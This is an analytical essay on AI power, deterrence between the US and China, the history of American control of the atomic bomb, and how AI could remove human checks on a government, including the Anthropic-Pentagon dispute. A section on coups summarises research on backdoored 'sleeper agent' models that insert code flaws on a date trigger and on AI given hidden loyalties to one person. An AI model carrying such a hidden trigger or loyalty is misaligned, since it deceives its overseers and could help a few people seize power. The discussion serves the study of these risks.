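In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on a treaty. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, rivals sabotage any country that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Each government knows that its own bid would fail, so none tries. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the situation, since data centres are easy to hack and, if necessary, to bomb.

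They distinguish two kinds of superiority. A country with *subnuclear dominance* might be able to wreck a rival's power grid but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A *strategic monopoly* would remove that fear, and this is the kind rivals would act to prevent. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they recommend building data centres far from cities, making them partly transparent, and agreeing in advance on how each side would respond to various steps.

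This needs very little trust in American goodwill, but a lot of good judgement about when to attack. A computing run that designs medicines may look much like one that designs weapons, and the table above suggests that a government that loses little by sabotage could act on a few per cent chance that a run is for weapons. It might also hesitate for too long. Hendrycks and his colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

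| Arrangement | What the United States gives up | What China would still have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A promise alone | Very little | That every future American government will keep it |
| Coalition with vetoes | Freedom to act without its allies | That the allies would refuse |
| Joint project including China | Sole control of the best AI | That no better project exists in secret |
| Plan A | Its lead | That inspectors have found nearly all the chips |
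| Balance kept by sabotage | The safety of its own data centres | That it would notice a bid in time to stop it |

The arrangements most likely to reassure China are those in which the United States gives up its lead or risks losing it. This is a problem for the plans of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, which depend on both keeping the lead and reassuring China.

### What other governments can observe

Foreign leaders can't observe *q* directly, so they judge it by what American officials say and do. They had plenty of evidence in the autumn of 2026.

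In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks on AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, the next session was due on 27 November.

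The dialogue is useful even if it doesn't address domination. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects the two sides to report cases such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks such talks can build confidence. He also says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which he sees as an obstacle to cooperation. But that belief also reduces the pressure on Beijing to attack, because it keeps *p* well below one.

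Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Patell and Guest would class it as *cheap talk*, a statement that proves little because the speaker gives up nothing by making it.

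Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a Washington think tank's estimate that such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents, but it still extended a pause on its own curbs on mineral exports to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, explained that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient.

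Roosevelt's promises to Britain failed because Congress hadn't made them. In this case, Chinese officials thought a department of the president's own government had gone against his word, which is a generous description of a serious problem for the trust claim. Beijing can't tell from outside whether the president lost control of his officials or wanted the restrictions all along.

American officials also keep talking about winning. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump repeated his line that whoever wins the race wins after returning from Shenzhen, and Bessent said, "We must stay ahead." Such remarks may be meant for voters, but Beijing takes them as evidence that the Americans expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, offered the opposite message in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top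 Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he denied Washington wanted regime change but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. A single denial is also easy to make, so it is weak evidence of American intentions. Patell and Guest think that repeating it for years would count for something, though less than a change in what the United States builds.

Xi has responded by promising to help developing countries build their own AI and proposing an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). One would expect some of this from a country in second place, and the Soviet Union also favoured sharing scientific information when it was behind. But open-source models are hard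 to take back once people have copied them, so other countries can rely on this part of the offer with less trust than a promise of future access would require.

Trump's remark to Xi in Shenzhen illustrates the type shift problem. He said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. His term ends in January 2029, but a permanent American advantage would last long after that.

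Allies have seen American leadership change several times. The Pew Research Center has asked Germans whether they trust the American president to do the right thing in world affairs. In 2016, 86 per cent trusted Barack Obama. A year later, 11 per cent trusted Donald Trump. In 2021, 78 per cent trusted Joe Biden, and in 2025, with Trump back in office, fewer than 20 per cent trusted him. Germans were judging presidents rather than the country, and they may have misjudged some of them. But a German government planning for the next twenty years would be unwise to assume that it will usually be able to trust the president.

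Pew also asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. America came out ahead of China, as the weak version of the premise would predict, but neither was trusted by a majority in the typical country. The survey left out people in China, whose government has the most reason to ask whether the United States can be trusted.

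## Who controlled the bomb inside the United States

Foreigners who distrust an American president can still hope that Americans will restrain him. The atomic bomb was a hard test of this accountability claim. A small group of officials developed the most powerful weapon yet built without telling most of the people whose job was to supervise them.

### Hiding the money

In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, told Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2011), quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush wanted Congress to provide money that the president could spend as he liked. He feared leaks and doubted that any committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. Wellerstein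 points out that fear of the Nazis had led officials to keep secrets from their own overseers.

At first officials paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed more than they could get that way. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they got another $800 million. Stimson and Bush met a few congressional leaders in private, and brought General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, to impress those from the House. One senator got a phone call an hour before his meeting, telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. The money went into the military budget as "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who asked about it. Only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress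 knew what the money was for.

A few others came close to finding out about the bomb. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who inspected military sites at his own expense, kept asking to see the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and got in near the end of the war. In June 1943 a Senate committee on defence waste, chaired by Harry Truman, asked why the army was buying land near Pasco, Washington. The army was building its plutonium plant there, and according to OSTI, Groves turned to Stimson to stop the inquiry. Truman agreed to drop it.

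Wellerstein says Truman had worked out roughly what the project was for and even let it slip to a constituent. But nobody briefed him during his nearly three months as vice-president. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, he learned of the project the day after Roosevelt died. Stimson did not brief him fully until 25 April 1945, years after Soviet intelligence had learned of the project.

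Wartime secrecy was easy to defend, since Germany might have been building a bomb too, and the few legislators who knew could have refused the money. But the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes the project as a template for secret programmes after the war, which hid their budgets and told Congress as little as possible. The secrecy also protected the project from awkward questions about its cost, which reached about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

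### Eighteen people with a right to know

After the war the army backed a bill that would have left it with much of the power over atomic energy. Scientists from the bomb project campaigned against it. Congress rejected the bill for giving the military too much control, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on The President and the Bomb, a reference site that Wellerstein works on. McMahon's bill became law instead.

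The Act that Congress passed gave the bomb to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president chose with the Senate's approval. The commission owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. It could produce bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could force witnesses to testify.

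The Act also created *restricted data*, a category covering all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials or generating atomic power, unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was restricted without anyone having to classify it. On the usual reading, this included a new bomb design that a physicist worked out privately. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who wanted access.

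The joint committee was a real check. In 1948 Republican leaders in the Senate refused to consider Truman's nominees for full terms on the commission, and he had to accept a two-year extension. He complained in a statement published by the Truman Library (1948) that this brought "partisan politics" into the programme. But bringing politics into such decisions is part of a legislator's job in a democracy. The committee's weakness was that its members couldn't tell voters most of what they learned, so a voter who worried about the programme could judge only whether the eighteen members seemed trustworthy.

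Even the joint committee didn't always press to know the most important number, the size of the stockpile. In April 1947 the commissioners left it out of their written report to Truman and told him aloud. McMahon had just become the committee's chairman when he complained in 1949 about how few officials knew the figure. Congress was voting billions of dollars for bombers and aircraft carriers without knowing how many atomic bombs they would carry.

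### The president alone

The president didn't have sole control of the bomb at first. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that Groves drafted the order to attack Japanese cities, Stimson approved it, and Truman agreed informally without signing anything. Groves later called Truman's part a decision of "noninterference". This reading is contested, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *“The Most Awful Responsibility” and “American Experience”* (2026), a review by a friend of Wellerstein's, notes that it contradicts the usual view of Truman.

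Truman halted the atomic bombing on 10 August 1945 and from then on kept the decision to use the bomb for himself. Groves had just reported that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President".

Truman kept the bombs away from the armed forces too. The Act left them with the commission unless the president ordered a transfer. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) describes how Forrestal went to the White House on 21 July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, to ask Truman to give the military all of them. The Joint Chiefs unanimously supported the request. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before using it. He added that the military could spread the bombs around for quick delivery,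 and that its experience would help designers improve them.

These were sensible arguments, but his colleagues presented them badly. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, compared the bomb to goods that improve once salesmen hear what customers dislike. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". *Meeting at the White House* (1948), the National Security Archive's note of the discussion, records Truman's answer that responsibility for using the bomb was his and he intended to keep it. Truman turned Forrestal down two days later. By the end of his presidency he had let the military hold only nine complete bombs, which it kept on Guam from 1951.

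Royall had asked in May who could order an atomic attack, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might do so "on their own initiative". Nobody had officially settled the question in almost three years. In September the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, answered it in a secret paper, NSC-30. The paper left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required", without saying what would justify an attack or whom he had to consult. One State Department official had thought the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs might share the authority, according to *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* in The President and the Bomb.

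The president's sole authority restrained the generals, but it also meant that nobody could stop the president. An example with invented numbers shows why both are true. Suppose that in a crisis the Joint Chiefs would want to use the bomb 50 per cent of the time, a cautious president 10 per cent of the time and a reckless one 80 per cent, and that what the president wants doesn't depend on what the Chiefs want.

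| Who can order an attack | Chance of an attack under a cautious president | Chance of an attack under a reckless president |
|---|---|---|
| Either the president or the Chiefs | 55% | 90% |
| Only the president | 10% | 80% |
| Both must agree | 5% | 40% |

Reserving the decision for the president, as Truman did, was much better than letting the Chiefs decide for themselves, provided the president was someone like Truman. With a reckless president, it made little difference. Requiring two people to agree would have been safer in both cases, but it would have slowed the response to a surprise attack and might have made such an attack harder to deter.

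The United States had negotiated an end to Britain's veto over the bomb eight months before NSC-30, so by the autumn of 1948 nobody outside the White House had a formal right to block its use. Congress still had the power to declare war, but the bombers could have carried out the Trojan plan in about a month. In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law, only the President" could authorise use of the bomb, but no law reserved that decision to him. Truman's sole authority rested on his own directives and on the commission's custody of the bombs.

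NSC-30 also argued against a public debate, which it said would confront Americans with a moral question too early and encourage the Soviets to doubt American resolve. If the public was ever to decide, the document said, the decision should come during "an actual emergency", when people would be frightened and have little time to think. But public debate wouldn't necessarily have restrained the government. George Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American soldiers.

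Truman's successors kept his authority over nuclear weapons but dropped some of his precautions. Arms Control Today (2025) notes that Dwight Eisenhower moved most of the weapons to the armed forces. By January 1961 the military held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, later said he had told commanders at the time to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no legal power to block a nuclear order, so his precaution would have worked only if officers had been willing to disobey the president.

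### Deciding on the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight who attended opposed an all-out effort. Six feared the hydrogen bomb could become a weapon of genocide, and the other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing". Three of the five commissioners agreed with the advisers. McMahon and most of the joint committee wanted the bomb and lobbied Truman hard for it.

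Hardly anyone else knew about the question until 1 November, when Edwin Johnson, a senator on the joint committee, mentioned the new weapon on television. Truman was furious and ordered an end to the leaks. Newspapers began to discuss the idea, but the scientists who understood it best had secret clearances and couldn't join in.

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. When Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, Truman cut him short and asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon. When he heard that they could, he said that the United States had no choice. That day, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He didn't mention that most of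 the commissioners and all the scientific advisers at the October meeting had opposed a crash programme. The advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. A few weeks after the announcement, the commission had about 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because an article by the physicist Hans Bethe discussed the hydrogen bomb in too much detail, although Bethe said the facts were already public.

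A public debate probably wouldn't have changed the decision. Polls found that a large majority of Americans wanted the weapon, and so did the joint committee, the part of Congress that knew most about it. Truman could also point out, correctly, that the Soviets were working on one. But voters formed their opinion without hearing the case against the weapon from the people who knew it best, and they would have had no more say in the decision even if they had been more doubtful.

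### The plutonium injections

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients, none of whom could expect any benefit from it. Thousands of workers were handling plutonium, and the doctors wanted to know how quickly the body excretes it so they could estimate a worker's exposure from a urine sample. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized at Oak Ridge after a car accident. The others were in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco, and included a four-year-old boy with bone cancer.

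The fullest account is the October 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994. It found that doctors had apparently not asked the patients for consent, except possibly the last one, and that they probably didn't tell him the injection contained plutonium.

The army ran the project when the injections began, but the civilian commission had taken over by the time of the last one, in July 1947. That April, the commission's general manager had ruled that such experiments needed the patient's consent and some hope of helping the patient, but the July injection went ahead without any such hope. Also that April, an official wrote that the commission should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and should classify such papers as secret. Data on how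 fast patients excrete plutonium would have been of little use to a Soviet bomb designer, and the advisory committee concluded that the commission had kept the injections secret mainly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

The secrecy lasted for decades. In 1973 government-funded scientists examined surviving patients and dug up the bodies of dead ones without telling the patients or their families the real reason. The joint committee, which could have called any of the doctors to testify, never made the injections public. A few press reports appeared in 1976, and a congressional report criticised the experiments in 1986. The public did not learn the victims' names until 1993, when Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of them. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then opened the files. Clinton apologised in 1995, and the government later paid compensation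 to families.

One can fairly call this a success for democracy, because a newspaper, a cabinet secretary and a presidential committee exposed a government crime, and nobody went to prison for writing about it. A dictatorship might never have admitted it. But the exposure came nearly fifty years after the first injection, when almost all the patients were dead, and none of the responsible officials faced punishment. Exposure that late can help families get compensation, but it comes too late to protect the patients.

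### Why nobody used the bomb to take power

On the main question, the record favours the accountability claim. The armed forces wanted control of the bombs, President Truman refused, and the generals obeyed him. In November 1948 Truman was the only leader with atomic weapons, yet he faced an election that nearly everyone expected him to lose. He campaigned by train and won. In January 1953, by then deeply unpopular, he left office and handed control of the bombs to his Republican successor.

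American institutions deserve some of the credit for Americans keeping control of their government during the atomic monopoly. But the bomb would also have been almost useless to a president who wanted to stay in power illegally. He couldn't have used it to arrest a judge, break a strike or find out who was organising a protest, and nobody would have believed a threat to destroy Chicago. He would still have needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, many of whom would have refused. Although the monopoly gave the government enormous power over foreigners, it added very little to its power over Americans, so this history is weak evidence about what would happen with a technology that could be used on them.

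The secrecy rules were more useful against citizens than the bomb was. In 1954, after the FBI had followed Oppenheimer and tapped his phone for years, the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which he had expressed in confidential advice the government had asked for. He kept his job at Princeton and could speak freely about anything that wasn't secret, but he never advised the government on weapons again, and other scientists could see what had happened to him. The Department of Energy cancelled the decision in 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

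## How AI could remove the checks on a democratic government

No police force or militia in the United States could stop the armed forces from seizing power, yet no general has seriously tried. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses this record to argue that the government can be trusted with superintelligence. He writes that the military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, but that the constitution, the courts and customs such as generals refusing illegal orders have kept it under control for hundreds of years.

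Aschenbrenner has much less faith in the rules AI companies write for themselves, which he says collapsed the first time they were tested. He was probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. He doesn't want any chief executive to command superintelligence, just as he wouldn't want one to command the nuclear arsenal. He calls it an enormous achievement of civilisation that the government has the biggest guns, because this lets people settle disagreements in court instead of fighting.

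This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to companies, but a footnote in the same chapter weakens the case for trusting the government with it. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and adds that the staff wouldn't have to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president whose AI had replaced most soldiers wouldn't need their cooperation to seize power either.

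### How refusal works

Courts and constitutions restrain a leader only if enough people act on them. A judge can order a prisoner's release, but a guard has to open the cell. Some of the clearest examples of this come from leaders who tried to break the rules.

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. This was an attempted *self-coup*, a seizure of unlawful power by a leader who already holds office legally. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting people. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he had not obeyed. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and the 190 who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. It lasted about six hours in total. If Yoon had sent robots that followed his orders, they might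 have prevented the vote.

Officials have refused American presidents too. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe instead. The following year Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line fired the prosecutor. But the public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months after the firing.

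AI could make an illegal plan more likely to succeed by reducing the number of officials who could refuse to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs ten officials, each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the plan succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If AI does the work of seven of them, it succeeds 51 per cent of the time, and if the leader needs only one official, 80 per cent. Real officials influence each other, so one refusal may encourage more. A leader can also replace people who refuse, as Nixon did.

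Repression has also taken a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every sixty people. At that ratio, the United States would need more than five million watchers. AI that can transcribe calls and read messages could do most of this work with a small staff.

American officials have sometimes cooperated when they should have refused. In 1942 the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes and into camps, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the West Coast. The need for human cooperation is an unreliable check that tends to fail when the victims are unpopular, but it's hard to think of another check that has worked without it.

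### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, examines how heads of state, military officers or company executives might use AI to take power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and the host start with how coups happen without AI. This baseline is useful because AI would mainly change how many people the plotters have to win over. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

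| Development | What it means | Safeguards the report suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | AI systems in the army or government obey one person even against the law | Rules that official AI must follow the law and must not help anyone seize power |
| Hidden loyalties | A system seems normal, but someone has secretly trained it to serve them | Independent audits of models and strong security inside the companies that train them |
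| Exclusive access | A small group has much more capable AI than everyone else | Sharing capabilities with other branches of government, and buying from several developers |

A government could openly, and even legally, build a military loyal to one leader. If it replaces soldiers with machines, it has to decide whom the machines obey, and the commander-in-chief is the obvious choice.

There is some evidence that AI models could be given hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that had to hold in thousands of unforeseen situations would probably be harder to build than a reaction to a date, and nobody has shown that a widely used model has a hidden loyalty.

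Aschenbrenner recommends something close to exclusive access. He wants a few hundred researchers to work at a secure location, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. This would make it harder for China to steal their work, but also harder for a researcher to tell Congress that something was wrong. As with the atomic bomb, secrecy meant to keep information from foreigners can easily keep it from the people who are supposed to supervise the project.

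### Where Amodei draws the line

In his January essay, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of 50 million geniuses. He writes that if the geniuses simply followed instructions, they would be "essentially a country of mercenaries". One of his five main worries is that someone powerful would use such a country to seize power.

He concedes that this could happen in a democracy. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. He adds that some of the safeguards are already weakening in some democracies.

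Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because they could help defend a democracy. He would allow them only with strict oversight because he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

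The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches already restricts surveillance at home, but Amodei thinks this isn't enough. The government could probably record everything people say on public streets without breaking the law. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most of the population. Amodei would support new civil-liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

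These limits fit awkwardly with the entente, because drones built to defend Taiwan could also patrol Chicago. The laws Amodei is relying on to prevent that domestic use don't exist yet.

### Whether winning could damage democracy

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American victory in the race to superintelligence could itself bring down the democracy it was meant to protect. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that a country with superintelligence would defeat any state without it. The people who controlled the technology, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States. A coup would become far more likely, and democracy would survive only if those few people were both well-meaning and competent.

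They think a race would make this worse, because the winning project would have to work quickly, in secret and without asking the public. They write that if nobody can find effective limits on such a system, the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism".

Power over other countries doesn't automatically give a government power over its own citizens. The atomic bomb didn't help a president arrest senators, and a way of finding Chinese submarines wouldn't either. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect superintelligence to provide general abilities such as hacking, surveillance and cheap robot troops, which could much more plausibly be used against citizens. A dictator in Beijing could use them in the same way, so this is a reason to avoid a race more than a reason to let China win one. Still, anyone who defends the race because America is a democracy has to explain how America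 would remain one afterwards.

### Reasons for calm

Several companies now build models of broadly similar ability, so a plotter who controlled one would face opponents who had the others. This protects well against a rogue chief executive but less well against a president, who can buy from whichever company looks least closely at how its models will be used. Aschenbrenner's single national project would remove this protection altogether.

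Slow adoption of drones and robots may protect democracy more. The armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and roughly 18,000 agencies, most of them local, police the country. Replacing all these people would take many years, and voters would notice. But slow adoption would also delay the American advantage over China, which depends on the same machines, and make a decisive strategic advantage less likely. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, the machines that replace it would be available for use at home as well.

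Courts and elections would still exist. Federal judges serve for life, and thousands of state and local offices run elections, so no single order can cancel one. But courts have no soldiers, and even the marshals who carry out their orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a court order to admit black pupils to a school in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower had to send the army to enforce it. When a president and a court disagree, the outcome depends on which of them armed officials obey. If AI systems did the work of those officials, whoever decided how to train the systems could settle that years in advance.

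### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement about what the American government could do with AI went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

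Anthropic said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company in February that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never let them hold "any veto power" over it.

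Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a finding that its products endanger national security, or perhaps use an emergency production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

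The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the measures. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She noted that officials had threatened to declare the company essential, called it a danger days later, and then kept negotiating with it. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

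The appeals court in Washington ruled differently under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a company's financial losses mattered less than the risk of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said that its conduct was what mattered under the law.

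Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor.

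On 18 November the administration opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies can use it.

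The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, because voters elected the president and not Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Aschenbrenner doesn't want chief executives to command military AI either.

But a promise to obey the law protects citizens less than it seems to. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and the law may already allow something dangerous. For example, agencies have bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers, although they would generally need a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company.

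Anthropic's refusal resembled Richardson's. The government could turn to another supplier, but the refusal made public a question that most voters would otherwise never have heard about. The penalties may matter more in the long run, because they could discourage rivals from setting limits of their own. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Courts protected the company in one of two cases, which is some protection, but a cautious executive would not count on it.

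### The president as the guardrail

In September, while the case continued, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that Trump wanted no guardrail on AI except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president who used AI to stay in power would be more dangerous if he were strong and smart, though those qualities might well help a president stop a reckless company or a foreign attack.

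On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

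Outside auditors who closely examined how companies train their models might find a hidden loyalty. But the accord covers the conduct of companies and leaves the government free to use AI as it likes. According to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026), Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead his new AI force in October. That puts the official who oversees the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy too, and the president can dismiss him at any time.

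### Checks that might work

The simplest proposal is to give the Senate a say in who runs the project. *Situational Awareness* suggests this in a footnote about the secrecy of the wartime bomb project. Senators can use confirmation to demand commitments from a nominee as well as to screen out bad candidates. In 1973 they made Elliot Richardson promise to protect the Watergate prosecutor's independence before they confirmed him as attorney general, and his promise was one reason he refused Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor.

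The Senate can't make a president keep a good appointee, though. Presidents dismiss officials and fill vacancies with temporary ones, who can often serve for months without a Senate vote. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous stretch to last about a year, so a few months could matter.

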